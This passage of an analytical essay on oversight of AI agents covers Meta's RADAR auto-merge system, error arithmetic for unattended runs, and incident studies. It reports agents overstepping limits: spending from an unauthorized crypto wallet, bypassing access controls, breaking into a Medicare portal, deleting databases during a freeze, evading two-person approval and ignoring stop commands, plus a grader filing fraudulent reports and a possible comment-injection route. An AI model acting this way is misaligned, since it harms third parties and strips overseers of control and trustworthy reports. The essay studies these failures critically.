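This is one person's account of one repository, but the difference between written rules and permissions applies generally. A written rule makes a forbidden action less likely, which lowers p in the break-even rule by an unknown amount. A permission on the server makes the action impossible, and so removes one kind of loss altogether, as long as the agent can't change the permission or use an account that has it. A company should therefore use permissions to prevent losses it can't accept and keep written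 rules for matters of style. Grazier goes further, either writing an automatic check that blocks a bad change or leaving the choice to the agent.

Permitting an action doesn't make it safer. A person can still merge a bad change, and Nolla's AI can still pick the wrong cream from its approved list.

Grazier also forbids the agents to propose reviewing only a sample of changes, or letting any class of work ship on tests alone. Grazier argues that a long review queue means the changes are too large. Smaller changes are easier to read, but the total amount of code stays the same, and Grazier accepts being the bottleneck. Reviewing every change may be right for a product that holds people's private data, where a mistake would mostly hurt others and a leak can't be undone. It is harder to justify for a spelling correction. Grazier doesn't report how many faults the reviews catch, so outsiders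 can't tell which changes are worth reviewing.

### Caps, rollback and a way back to full review

A volume cap is an enforced limit on how much an agent can do before somebody checks its work. Suppose a fault makes the shop's agent refund $20 on each of 50,000 old orders. Without a cap, it could pay out $1 million within the hour. If the payment system allows only 200 refunds a day and the accounts team would notice the fault within three days, the most the shop can lose is $12,000. A cap lets the company set its maximum loss even when it can't estimate how much it would lose without one. Osmani recommends similar limits on an agent's time, computing cost, number of attempts and number of parallel workers.

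Rollback, or returning to an earlier state, works only if people notice the problem in time. A shop that keeps old versions of its data for seven days but audits once a month will often find a mistake after it has deleted the good copy. Delaying some irreversible actions can make them reversible until the delay ends. For example, an agent could hide a customer's account at once and let the system erase it 30 days later, which gives the customer time to object.

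Before the company reduces review, it should also set the conditions for restoring full review. In Utah's acne pilot, a severe adverse event must be reported to the regulators within 24 hours, and it pauses the AI's independent prescribing and restores physician review of every prescription. One event is enough reason to restore review when the harm is that serious, but not when the mistake is ordinary. If the insurer audits 100 claims a day and 0.1% are defective, auditors will find a defect about every ten days even if the defect rate hasn't changed.

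For ordinary defects, the insurer could restore full review if auditors find at least four defects in 1,000 audits. At the usual defect rate of 0.1%, about 2% of such batches would reach four by chance. If the rate rose to 1%, about 99% would. Waiting for the fourth defect reduces false alarms but delays the warning. If auditors check 1% of claims, about 400 defective claims would go out before they found the fourth, compared with 100 before the first. A company that can't accept that delay would have to audit a larger share of claims.

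Human review should also resume when the system changes, even if audits have found no problems. Doctronic's physicians called 31% of its AI's decisions not to renew a prescription "overly cautious", and one of the company's founders says it can tune the AI to approve more. The tuned version would approve some prescriptions that the old one referred to a physician, and physicians' agreement with the old version's approvals would not be evidence that these additional approvals were right.

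## A worked case: code changes merged without a human reviewer at Meta

Meta combines several of these controls in RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), a system that approves and merges some code changes without a human reviewer. Meta's engineers, who describe the system in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, built it because developers were writing more code than their colleagues could review. In one year, the number of changes per developer rose by 51% and the lines per change roughly doubled, so each developer produced about three times as much code. The engineers attribute over 80% of the growth in the number of changes to AI agents. Meanwhile, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell.

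### One change, from runbook to merge

Some of the agent-written changes come from RACER, a system that tidies up code by following *runbooks*, each of which contains the instructions for one type of job. Suppose a runbook tells RACER to remove feature switches that have been on for every user for a year. RACER deletes one of these switches from the code that displays photo captions, along with the code that ran when the switch was off, and submits the change. RADAR then takes it through six stages:

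1. RADAR classifies the change by who or what wrote it, in this case a RACER runbook.
2. It checks that the runbook is eligible. The runbook needs a clean record over the previous 60 days, must be under its daily cap, and must not be on a deny list.
3. Fixed rules exclude whole categories of code. Open-source code, code that falls under SOX (an American law on financial reporting) and code that requires additional reviews all go to a person.
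4. A machine-learned model, the Diff Risk Score, estimates how likely the change is to cause an incident in the live product, and RADAR compares the score with a threshold.
5. A language model reads the code. It looks for signs of safety, such as the removal of unused code, and signs of risk, such as a change to business logic that needs human judgement. RADAR goes ahead only if the model finds no sign of risk and has a confidence of at least 8 out of 10.
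6. Automated tests run. If the change passes, RADAR merges it after a delay, during which a person can still reject it.

A change that fails at any stage goes to a human reviewer. If nobody looks at the caption change during the delay, it enters the shared code without individual human review.

The confidence score in the fifth stage is presumably the model's own rating, so an 8 doesn't mean that 80% of such changes are safe. The Princeton researchers found that agents' confidence has been a poor guide to which of their answers are right. Meta could check the rating by publishing how many changes at each score from 8 to 10 later caused problems.

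Not every change goes through all six stages. Some automated changes come from ordinary programs, like Spotify's older transformations. A person approves the program once, and its changes then skip the risk score and the language model. If a language model writes the edits, RADAR checks each one separately, because the edits can differ from one another.

Changes by human authors go through two steps. The first, RADAR Verification, allows the author to merge immediately and have a colleague review the change afterwards. The second, RADAR Approval, applies stricter criteria and can waive that later review. The author can always wait for a human reviewer instead. To use the system, authors must belong to an on-call rotation, which makes it more likely that someone who knows the code will be available if it breaks.

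### What the percentiles mean

RADAR's risk thresholds are percentiles. The table shows how many of 1,000 changes would qualify at each one.

| Who or what wrote the change | Threshold | Changes that qualify out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A human author | 5th percentile by default | The safest 50 |
| An agent without an established record | 20th percentile by default | The safest 200 |
| A runbook with a strong safety record | 50th percentile | The safest 500 |

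Agents get a looser threshold than employees, probably because a runbook does one narrow job that people have vetted, and does it often enough to build up a record, while an employee's next change could be almost anything.

A percentile ranks changes by risk relative to each other and doesn't measure how likely any of them is to fail. The safest 20% of a very risky set of changes could still be risky. If agents started to write worse code overall and Meta recalculated the ranking, the same 20th-percentile threshold would admit riskier changes than before. A company that copies this design should also track how often changes near the threshold cause problems.

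Each organisation within Meta can replace the default thresholds with its own. One has relaxed the threshold for automated sources so far that the risk score has effectively no influence and the language model decides. About 26% of changes pass RADAR Verification, although the default would admit only the safest 5%, which suggests that looser settings may be common. The rate may also be high because it covers only changes that had already passed the eligibility rules, which would make them safer than average.

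### Sixty days and 2,000 changes a day

A runbook earns its clean record after 60 days with no production incidents, few reverts (a revert undoes a merged change), few rejections by human reviewers, and a minimum number of merged changes. The record is kept by runbook, not by type of edit, so RADAR can block one runbook for its past reverts while accepting another that makes identical edits.

A clean record is stronger evidence when it covers more changes. Daily caps range from 10 changes to 2,000. A runbook that merges 10 a day completes 600 in 60 days. By the rule of three, 600 changes without an incident show only that its incident rate is probably below 0.5%. If Meta then raised its cap to 2,000 a day, a 0.5% rate would mean ten incidents a day. Raising the cap in steps, with a new clean record required at each level, would be much safer.

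The highest cap, 2,000 changes a day for a single runbook, doesn't restrict ordinary work very much. According to *RADAR at Meta* (Vaughan, 2026), RACER generates about 3,000 changes a week, and one runbook at that cap could merge that many in less than two days. The cap mainly limits the damage from a runbook that goes wrong, though it could still let through 2,000 bad changes before anyone noticed.

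### The work that remains

RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them, or 62%, by the time the engineers reported their results. People still do a good deal of work around it:

- They vet each automated source before RADAR accepts changes from it.
- They set each organisation's thresholds and decide which sources it permits.
- They maintain the deny list of runbooks, and the lists of files and phrases that always send a change to a person.
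- They review the changes that RADAR turns down, which could be most of the other 203,570.
- They investigate incidents. A single incident ends a runbook's clean record for 60 days, and people can also block the runbook permanently.

The 331,720 merged changes include some that employees wrote, and colleagues reviewed some of those after the merge. Meta's engineers don't break the total down by source, so outsiders can't calculate the share that no person handled individually.

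RACER probably produced less than half of the 535,000 changes, since at 3,000 a week it would need more than three years to produce them all. Other AI tools at Meta also write changes, but the evidence about agent-written code must still come from fewer changes than the total.

### Why lower failure rates prove little

RADAR-reviewed changes had one third the revert rate of other changes and one fiftieth the rate of production incidents. Both differences are far too large to be due to chance. But RADAR selects changes that look safe, so these should fail less often whoever reviews them. Vaughan makes the same point, and Meta's engineers acknowledge that the comparison doesn't establish cause.

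Selection could even hide a decline in safety. Suppose people review 50,000 simple changes and 50,000 complicated ones, and engineers later revert 0.5% of the simple changes and 3% of the complicated ones. RADAR then takes over the simple changes, and their revert rate doubles to 1%. That is one third of the rate for other changes, just as Meta reports, but ending human review has caused 250 extra reverts. If the revert rate for simple changes had been 2% under human review, RADAR would have halved it, and the ratio would be the same.

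The time saved might justify the extra reverts. At five minutes per review, the company in this example saves over 4,000 hours, and by the break-even rule it comes out ahead if 250 extra reverts take up less time than that. But to apply the rule, the company needs the number of extra reverts, which it can't get from the ratio.

Selection probably also explains why the incident ratio is much better than the revert ratio. The Diff Risk Score predicts incidents, so choosing changes with low scores should reduce incidents more than reverts. Engineers revert changes for many other reasons, sometimes as a precaution.

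Colleagues learn about each other's code by reviewing it, and automatic approval removes some of that learning. The engineers consider this loss acceptable for now because RADAR-reviewed changes are "qualitatively different" from the changes that people typically review. If so, the failure rates of the two groups of changes aren't comparable.

Three features of the measurement could make RADAR look better still:

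- Every safe change that RADAR takes over leaves a riskier mix for human reviewers. The rate for other changes then rises, and RADAR looks better by comparison even if its own rate stays the same.
- Somebody has to notice a fault before anyone can revert it. If nobody has read a change, some of its faults may take longer to come to light, and engineers may fix others without a revert.
- The rates cover all the changes that RADAR reviewed, not just those it merged. If nobody ever merged the other 203,570, none of them could have failed, and the rates among merged changes would be 54% and about one thirty-first of the comparison rates. If people did merge them, the figures mix changes that a person approved with changes that only RADAR approved.

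A footnote contains more relevant evidence. Experts examined every incident and apparently concluded that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them, though the wording is ambiguous. Their conclusion deserves some weight, because people who know that a change caused an incident tend to overestimate how easy it was to spot. However, the engineers don't give the number of incidents. If there were ten, reviewers might still catch as many as a quarter of such incidents in future. The footnote also doesn't cover reverts.

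### A comparison that would isolate the effect

Meta could measure how RADAR affects safety by sending a random half of the changes RADAR approves to human reviewers before merging. Both halves would be equally risky to begin with, so any difference in failures would come from the human review. The reviewers shouldn't know that RADAR had approved the changes, because knowing might make them read less carefully.

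At the rates in the example above, the trial would need only about 4,700 changes in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling in reverts. RADAR has reviewed as many as 25,000 changes in a day, so Meta could collect enough within days. Human review of one half would take about 390 hours at five minutes per change. Incidents are rarer and would need a much longer trial. If the incident rate were one in 10,000 with human review and twice that without it, each half would need about 235,000 changes.

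The engineers didn't make this comparison, but they could have made a similar one after Meta relaxed a risk threshold from the 25th percentile to the 50th. Changes between those two points, which would previously have gone to human reviewers, became eligible for automatic approval. Comparing the failure rates of changes in that band before and after the change in threshold would hold the risk score roughly constant.

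The engineers instead report that RADAR's approval rate reached 60% after the change, but they don't give the earlier rate. As evidence of safety, they repeat the ratios of one third and one fiftieth, which cover all 535,000 changes together and so could hide a serious decline after the threshold changed. If engineers had reverted 0.8% of the first 400,000 changes and 1.6% of the next 135,000, the overall rate would still be 1%, which is one third of 3%. The engineers may be right that the wider threshold didn't reduce safety, but these figures can't support that conclusion. They also warn that new sources, model updates and revised rules may have coincided with the new threshold.

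The deferred reviews could supply further evidence, because a colleague who reads a change that its author merged after RADAR Verification in effect audits RADAR's assessment. Meta could publish how often these reviews found faults and how serious the faults were.

### A reduction of "over 330%"

Meta's engineers also report that RADAR reduced the median time from submitting a change to closing it by "over 330%". A time cannot fall by more than 100%, so they may mean that changes with a human reviewer took 330% longer, for example 43 hours compared with 10, which is a reduction of 77%. If they mean that those changes took 3.3 times as long, for example 33 hours compared with 10, the reduction is 70%.

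Faster review doesn't seem to explain all of the 70% reduction in total time. The median time that changes spent waiting for and undergoing review fell by only 35%. Even if changes had previously spent all their time in review, this would account for only half of the reduction. The calculation is rough because medians don't add up exactly, but it suggests that RADAR's changes were also quicker to finish for other reasons, perhaps because simple changes need fewer corrections from their authors.

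The engineers describe a *difference in differences* comparison, which could in principle separate these effects. It measures how much one group changed over time and subtracts how much another group changed. This removes any constant difference between simple and complicated code changes, provided the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. But the engineers don't publish the full model, and their table of results compares RADAR's changes with human-reviewed ones, so some of the reported saving may just reflect the difference between simple and complicated changes.

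Other companies may get different results even if they copy the design, because Meta keeps much of its code in one large repository, with standard tools and extensive automated testing. RADAR's record also may not carry over to other kinds of change, such as changes to configuration, the settings that control how software runs. Meta's *The state of the research* (2025) identifies configuration changes as another large source of incidents and describes the models for predicting their risk as less mature than those for code.

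### GreenLight and open-source code

In November 2026 the approach spread to PyTorch, which began at Meta and is a widely used open-source library for building AI models. InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026) reports that GreenLight, an open-source counterpart to RADAR, lets an AI reviewer approve pull requests from PyTorch's maintainers, the people who look after its code.

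RADAR's results are weak evidence of how well this plan will work, because Meta's system excludes open-source code. PyTorch (2026) announced the plan in May in a playbook for AI coding. As evidence, it said that RADAR's approvals inside Meta had been good, but it gave no figures.

The plan was more cautious than RADAR, though. Automatic approval would be available only to maintainers who could already approve changes to the same files, and it was meant to speed up easily reviewed changes without lowering the standard for merging. Under the playbook, people who use AI instead of writing code by hand should also read every line, and no unreviewed AI-generated code may enter the main repository. If maintainers follow these rules, at least one person still reads every change under GreenLight, whereas RACER's changes may have no human reader.

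The request to read every line is a written rule that software can't easily enforce, so a maintainer could have an agent write a change, skim it, and let GreenLight approve it. PyTorch could estimate how often this happens by asking maintainers to explain a random sample of their approved changes.

Approving a pull request in PyTorch can also determine what an AI tool trusts. PyTorch's *mergedog* (2026) describes an AI tool that helps approved pull requests through testing and can push its own changes. Once a maintainer approves a pull request, the tool treats its exact code and all the visible text on its page, including comments, as trusted. If an AI reviewer's approval had the same effect, the tool might act on a malicious comment when no maintainer had read the page. Restricting GreenLight to maintainers' pull requests would reduce this risk but not remove it if outsiders could comment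 on them.

Similar tools are becoming easier to adopt. Since September, GitHub has offered paying customers a preview of AI approval for code changes (*Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). The feature is off by default, and an administrator can turn it on for a single repository or a whole company. InfoQ reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Sonar, a maker of code-checking tools, have described similar arrangements in which people still review risky changes.

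Supporters and critics of automatic approval disagree partly about what code review is for. The web-hosting company Vercel, in *58 percent of prs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*, distinguishes agreeing on what to build from verifying that it works. It argues that most changes to a mature product need only verification, which AI does well, and that requiring a person to approve every small styling change slows engineers down without making the code safer.

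Lamb (2026), in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, objects that a lot of AI-generated code is correct but solves the wrong problem, or one that nobody has. Such a change could pass tests and AI review because nothing in it is broken. Lamb helps maintain Apache DataFusion, an open-source system for querying data, where open pull requests grew from about 300 in the summer to 500 by mid-October. One account opened 12 in under three hours. Lamb has not yet seen valuable software in everyday use that agents write and maintain while people read little of the code.

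Lamb's objection is much weaker against GreenLight as PyTorch planned it. Maintainers know the project and have usually decided that a change is worth making before they submit it. The changes that worry Lamb come mostly from newcomers, who would still need a human reviewer, so GreenLight can reduce that backlog only by freeing some of the maintainers' time. Extending automatic approval to everyone would shorten the queue much faster, but then no human reviewer would check whether the project needs each change.

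## Running agents with nobody watching, and how it fails

Meta's RADAR waits before it merges a change, so a person still has some time to object. When an agent runs unattended, an early mistake can spoil all the work that follows, nobody answers the agent's questions, and people discover any harm afterwards.

### A hundred steps at 99%

The earlier example of errors accumulating over a long run assumed that an agent's steps are independent and that it never corrects a mistake. Under those assumptions, an agent with reliability p per step has a p^n chance of completing n steps without an error. At 99% reliability per step, its chance of completing 100 steps without an error is 0.99^100, or 37%. A 90% chance would require about 99.9% reliability per step, or about a tenth as many errors.

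Both assumptions are strong. For one thing, errors tend to cluster. Suppose the agent makes no mistakes on nine jobs in ten, but misunderstands the other one and gets 10% of the steps in that job wrong. It still gets 99% of all steps right, but it completes 90% of jobs without an error instead of 37%. The failed jobs are much worse, though, with about ten errors each.

Mistakes cluster because later steps depend on earlier ones. In the shipping fix, an agent that misread the delivery rules might put the wrong price into the code and then write a test that expects that price. The test would pass and hide the error.

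Agents also correct some of their own mistakes. The next table still assumes that steps are independent, but varies the share of errors the agent fixes before they affect the outcome.

| Errors the agent fixes itself | Chance that 100 steps leave no error |
|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| Half | 61% |
| 80% | 82% |
| 90% | 90% |

The share depends a lot on the kind of work. When a program crashes, a coding agent can see that it should try again, but an agent that emails the wrong customer gets no such signal. Many errors are also harmless, such as a search that finds nothing. The 37% is therefore a reasonable warning about long runs, but it doesn't predict well how any particular agent will do.

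By the same arithmetic, an agent has to redo more work when nobody checks along the way. Suppose a reviewer who misses nothing sends bad work back for the agent to redo. If the reviewer checks only after all 100 steps, the agent needs 2.7 attempts on average, or about 273 steps. Checking after every 20 steps reduces that to about 122. Real reviewers miss a lot, as the experiments on approval found, so the actual saving would be smaller. Software can do some of the intermediate checks, but only for mistakes that somebody has thought to test for.

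### Questions that nobody answers

Claude Code most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches. At night, when nobody is there to answer, the agent has to wait, skip the item or choose for itself. If a question comes up at 1:20 a.m. and a developer reads it at 9, waiting wastes nearly eight hours. If the agent guesses wrong, the developer may have to throw away a night's work. Guessing is sensible when the choice is easy to reverse and the agent records it, but not when the question is whether the agent has permission.

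*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes a test, published by OpenAI, in which a model in the GPT-5.6 Sol family found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers hadn't given it and made a payment from it to complete a task. The model's written reasoning began with doubt about whether it had permission, then gave reasons to proceed: the wallet's details were public, anybody could steal the money at any time, and the funds were "effectively abandoned". A person available to answer could have settled the question of permission immediately. The payment went through on 26 June, and OpenAI discovered it in September.

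In a second case, a government website blocked an internal OpenAI model, which bypassed the access controls and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. Its reasoning had repeatedly included the question of whether its actions were "ethical".

Software could look for passages like these and pause the run until a person replies. This would have helped in both cases, because the doubt came before the action. It wouldn't catch a model that acts without writing down any doubt, and it works only if somebody eventually reads the question.

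### 695 incidents and 12 kinds of failure

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), from Carnegie Mellon University, compares failures at low and high autonomy. The researchers searched two public repositories of AI incidents, which held 3,754 records in June 2026, for known agent products, an "agentic" tag, and "agent" or "bot" in the title. After removing duplicates, they checked the remaining 950 candidates against the linked news reports. They excluded 255, for instance because the system wasn't an agent or had caused no harm, and kept 695.

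Two of the researchers described what had gone wrong in 200 randomly chosen incidents and grouped similar descriptions together. After more than sixteen rounds of revision, the team had 12 failure modes. The two researchers then labeled every incident in the collection, assigning more than one failure mode if the reports supported it.

They also coded each incident's autonomy by what the people around the agent were doing when it failed. Autonomy was low if the user took part in each contribution the agent made, and high if the agent led the work while the user delegated, approved or observed. To test the method, both researchers independently coded a fifth of the incidents. Their agreement, measured by kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give), was 0.95 for autonomy and ranged from 0.74 to 0.93 for the failure modes.

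| Failure mode | What it means | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear agent role | People don't know it is an AI, or whose authority it has | 63 | 25 |
| Unclear provenance | People can't tell where information came from | 184 | 40 |
| Limited visibility | The user can't see what the agent is doing | 19 | 19 |
| Insufficient control | The user can't easily pause, redirect or limit it | 45 | 36 |
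| Boundary violation | The agent goes beyond what the user delegated | 170 | 91 |
| Undetected failure | Nobody notices an error before it spreads | 114 | 38 |
| No timely intervention | People see the problem too late to stop it | 6 | 54 |
| Failed intervention or handoff | An attempt to regain control doesn't work | 25 | 17 |
| No effective repair | Nobody can undo or properly correct the harm | 22 | 20 |
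| Behavioural drift | The agent gradually departs from its role | 43 | 13 |
| Overextended authority | Permission for one purpose carries over to others | 16 | 28 |
| Unhealthy dependency | The user relies on it for support or judgement | 49 | 5 |

All 12 failure modes occur at both levels of autonomy. According to Wang and colleagues, failures at the two levels differ in their form, how far they reach and whether anyone can reverse them.

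Having no time to intervene can do more harm at high autonomy. At low autonomy, Apple's software sent a notification naming the winner of a darts final before it had been played, which was embarrassing but correctable. At high autonomy, a coding agent deleted PocketOS's production database and its backups in about nine seconds, probably too fast for an employee watching the screen to stop it. The agent had used an access token issued for managing internet domains that also allowed destructive changes to live data.

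Agents can also harm people who never used them. One agent was exploring a gym's booking system and removed another member from a waiting list to see what it could do. When the user asked it to undo this, it could not restore the member's place.

Watching an agent isn't enough if the stop command doesn't work. A director of alignment at Meta saw an agent start deleting emails from her inbox and repeatedly told it from her phone to stop. It continued until she reached her computer and ended the process, by which time it had permanently deleted more than 200 emails.

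### Why incident counts give no failure rates

About two-thirds of the incidents (453) were at low autonomy and one-third (242) at high autonomy, but this doesn't show which is safer. Calculating a failure rate also requires the number of tasks that agents completed without trouble, which neither repository records. If agents had done 100 million tasks at low autonomy and 1 million at high autonomy, there would be about 4.5 incidents per million tasks at low autonomy and 242 at high autonomy, making high autonomy over fifty times as risky. If the task totals were swapped, low autonomy would be about 187 times as risky.

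The incidents are also only some of the failures that occurred. Somebody had to notice each failure, a journalist or researcher had to think it worth reporting, and a repository had to include it. Companies often catch failures internally and don't disclose them. The search also missed some incidents that were in the repositories. Wang and colleagues checked a random sample of 280 records it had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the study. At that rate, about 230 of the 2,775 records passed over would belong.

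Companies' own disclosures are just as selective. METR's list, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, includes 24 incidents from public sources. Twenty-one come from recent Anthropic system cards, the reports the company publishes with its models, and three come from an OpenAI blog post. The difference probably reflects how much each company had published more than how often its agents misbehave.

The two levels of autonomy are also hard to compare for other reasons. The incidents run from 2016 to 2026, and the high-autonomy ones are mostly recent, so the comparison is partly between old systems and new ones. Many of the low-autonomy incidents involve chatbots and voice assistants. High autonomy also includes agents whose users approved a plan first, so it isn't the same as unattended operation.

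It is less surprising than it sounds that all 12 modes occur at both levels, because the modes are broad. The researchers also developed them from a mostly low-autonomy collection, which they acknowledge may have shaped the result. They go too far in concluding that lowering autonomy changes which form of failure a deployment produces "rather than whether it produces one". Without failure rates, they can't rule out that lowering autonomy also makes failures much rarer.

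Their warning about approval steps is better supported, because a single incident is enough to show that a safeguard can fail. An agent may skip the approval step, the step may be missing for the one action that needed it, the person may approve without reading, or the agent may proceed on authority inherited from someone else.

### Replit's deleted database and Amazon's outage

For these two cases, Wang and colleagues used repository entries that summarise press reports, so the entries describe the damage more clearly than they explain who set up the agents' access.

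In July 2025, a company founder was using a coding agent made by Replit. The founder had imposed a freeze and repeatedly told the agent not to change anything. The agent ran destructive commands anyway and deleted the production database, which held the live product's data. It then reported that it had done so "without permission during an active code and action freeze". A model's account of its own actions can be wrong, but the founder's account agrees with this one.

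The founder learned of the deletion only after it was complete, too late to stop it. When the agent was given its access, Replit's product or the founder's settings could have blocked it from writing to the live database. The freeze was only a written instruction, like Grazier's original rule against merging.

In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, was assigned to fix a bug at AWS, the company's cloud computing business. It inherited the elevated access of the engineer it was working for. Changes to live systems normally needed approval from two people, but the engineer's access let Kiro bypass this requirement. Kiro decided to delete and recreate the environment, which took an AWS service offline in mainland China for about 13 hours.

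An engineer with the same access could have deleted the same environment, so it is reasonable to blame the access settings rather than the AI. But whoever gave the engineer that access was presumably relying on the engineer's judgement, which the agent did not have. Wang and colleagues make the similar point that a control meant to require a second person accepted the authority of someone who was no longer making the decision.

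A second engineer could have stopped the deletion if the sign-off rule had applied to the agent. Whoever configured Kiro could also have given it narrower access than the engineer had. Amazon had been warned by at least one similar disruption in the preceding months, but it tightened its review requirements only after this one. The separate identities and permissions that Amazon's Eric Brandwine described would prevent an agent from using an engineer's access, if Amazon applies them consistently.

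### The Medicare breach

In the third case, nobody who could have stopped the agent knew what it was doing. Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) reports that OpenAI's research team had an agent look into public spending on medicine. The agent tried several ways to get the information and broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs much of the timeline from emails and text messages that the Australian government released.

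| Date in eastern Australia | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, 4 to 5 a.m. | The agent fails to get non-public data from a health institute, then breaks into the Medicare portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach internally | 54 |
| 10 September, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI emails an address that takes security tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September, 2:12 p.m. | Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, finds the email in a daily sweep | 84 |
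| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese discloses the breach | 97 |

According to OpenAI's email, the model found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed patient records or personal information. The Australian government was still investigating when Albanese spoke, and had found no such evidence by then.

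According to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026), OpenAI said the breach occurred while it was training an internal model that lacked the safeguards on its public products. The case is evidence of what can happen when a persistent agent has internet access and no supervision, but if that explanation is correct, it isn't evidence of how often a commercial product would do this.

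OpenAI had the best opportunity to prevent the breach, by cutting the model off from the live internet before training began. Services Australia could also have prevented it by closing the hole in its portal. During the run, only OpenAI could have seen what the agent was attempting, but nobody was monitoring it. The break-in took place in the early morning in Australia, which was late morning on a Thursday at OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco, so the hour does not explain the lack of monitoring.

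The last failure was in how OpenAI reported the breach. OpenAI had documented it by 12 August, but took another 29 days to tell the agency, and then wrote to a general mailbox. For those four weeks, the portal had a serious vulnerability that OpenAI knew about but the portal's owner apparently did not. Albanese criticised the delay and the way OpenAI gave notice. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access and accepted that it should have handled its response better. Its strategy chief, Jason Kwon, apologised to members of parliament in October, according to White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*.

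### Nineteen published cases

By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, by Forlini's count. They dated from January to 6 October, but most took place in May or June, and OpenAI found or disclosed them months later. All four cases it added that week were from June, and it had learned of three only in August or September. According to iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, the agent that broke into the AI company Hugging Face was active for days, and people familiar with the investigation say OpenAI noticed only well after others had contained the threat.

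Bad runs are hard to catch partly because there are far more runs than any staff could read. The review that found the Medicare breach covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", so OpenAI has to rely on software to find the bad ones. Its software has been unreliable too. In the hospital-bed case, the AI model grading the task didn't consistently treat the break-in as a problem. In the case from 6 October, the misbehaving model was itself a grader, and it tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings.

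A grader that misses misconduct during training can also make it more common. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, has argued that graders probably rewarded successful cheating in OpenAI's earlier training runs. A model that gets a good score for breaking into a website will be more likely to try it again. Discovering misconduct late in a deployed product mostly prolongs the damage, but discovering it late in training can change how the next version behaves.

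OpenAI says it has since blocked models from the live internet during training and evaluation, improved its grading, and extended its monitoring to all such runs. Blocking internet access is the most convincing of these measures, because it doesn't depend on detecting a problem.

The 19 cases in billions of runs include only those that OpenAI detected and chose to publish, so the true failure rate may be higher. In *OpenAI flags concerning new AI behavior*, Chan (2026) quotes an analyst who welcomed the company's disclosure scheme as a step in the right direction but pointed out that it "remains internal and voluntary".

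### A vending business that went broke

Each of these failures happened within a single task. An agent that runs a business for weeks can also fail gradually, without making any one decision that looks disastrous.

In 2025 a Claude agent ran a vending business in the offices of The Wall Street Journal for three weeks. According to a summary by Wang and colleagues, customers repeatedly talked it into lowering prices and giving away stock. It set prices to zero, approved unsuitable purchases and bought a live fish, and the business went broke.

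A supervisor who approved each discount might not have done much better, because a single free snack is a trivial loss and may even be good for business. The problem shows up in the weekly accounts, so someone who compared takings with costs every Friday would probably have caught it. A rule in the payment system that blocked any sale below cost would probably have caught it too. Both checks count as fixed upkeep in the earlier formula, because neither needs a person to handle individual sales.

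The trial is a single run with a model from 2025, and newer models may be harder to persuade. The business also needed people, even if the agent made every commercial decision. Somebody presumably stocked the machine with cans, and anyone who reports a profit from a trial like this should subtract what that labor would cost.

### The argument against fully autonomous agents

Some researchers conclude that nobody should build agents with complete autonomy at all. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, made this case while working at Hugging Face, well before an OpenAI agent broke into the company. (Mitchell and Ghosh later also co-wrote "AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop".) They examined 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and safety, and asked how each fares as an agent gets more autonomy. Their argument has roughly five premises:

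1. Each increase in autonomy transfers some control from people to the system.
2. The underlying models are inaccurate and inconsistent, and their errors do more damage when fewer people are there to interrupt them.
3. A fully autonomous agent can write and run code that its developers didn't foresee, so it may get past the limits they set.
4. The possible harms include loss of life, and actions that are safe one at a time can be harmful in combination.
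5. Full autonomy has no clear benefit to set against these harms, while systems that keep some human control offer a better balance.

The first premise is close to a definition. The second is plausible, and the arithmetic of long runs supports it, but it doesn't establish how much the risk increases. For example, an agent that corrects spelling may become twice as risky when nobody reviews its work and still pose very little risk.

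The third premise matters most, and it depends on what "fully autonomous" means. Mitchell and colleagues define such systems as "capable of writing and executing their own code beyond predefined constraints", but their table of agent levels describes the top level only as a model that creates and executes new code. An ordinary coding agent that writes and runs a test is therefore fully autonomous by the table but not by the definition, provided it can't get out of the environment it works in. The argument is much stronger under the narrower definition.

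The example given for the fourth premise is a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way to North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the error. This is a good reason to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons, where one mistake could be catastrophic, but it has little bearing on work where the largest possible loss is small.

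The fifth premise is in some tension with the paper's own analysis, which finds that greater autonomy can also bring more help, efficiency and relevance. Mitchell and colleagues could answer that people can get most of these benefits while keeping some control. They argue similarly about artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system with broadly human abilities. Its supporters hope it could help with problems such as hunger and climate change, and Mitchell and colleagues reply that people should keep some control over it as well.

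One could object that reversible, contained work carries little risk, however autonomous the agent is. Suppose an agent rewrites old code all night inside a sandbox with no internet access, no customer data and no way to release anything. If it ruins the code, somebody deletes the copy in the morning, and the company has lost some computing time. Having a person approve each step would have cost a night's wages and, judging by the experiments on approval, would not have made the work much safer.

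Mitchell and colleagues needn't disagree, since a sandbox is a predefined constraint and the agent inside it isn't fully autonomous in their narrower sense. Their conclusion also allows agents to work without a human reviewing each item, because people can keep control by setting limits, checking that the agent stays within them and being able to shut it down. Their argument counts against having no human in the system, because then nobody would do any of those things.

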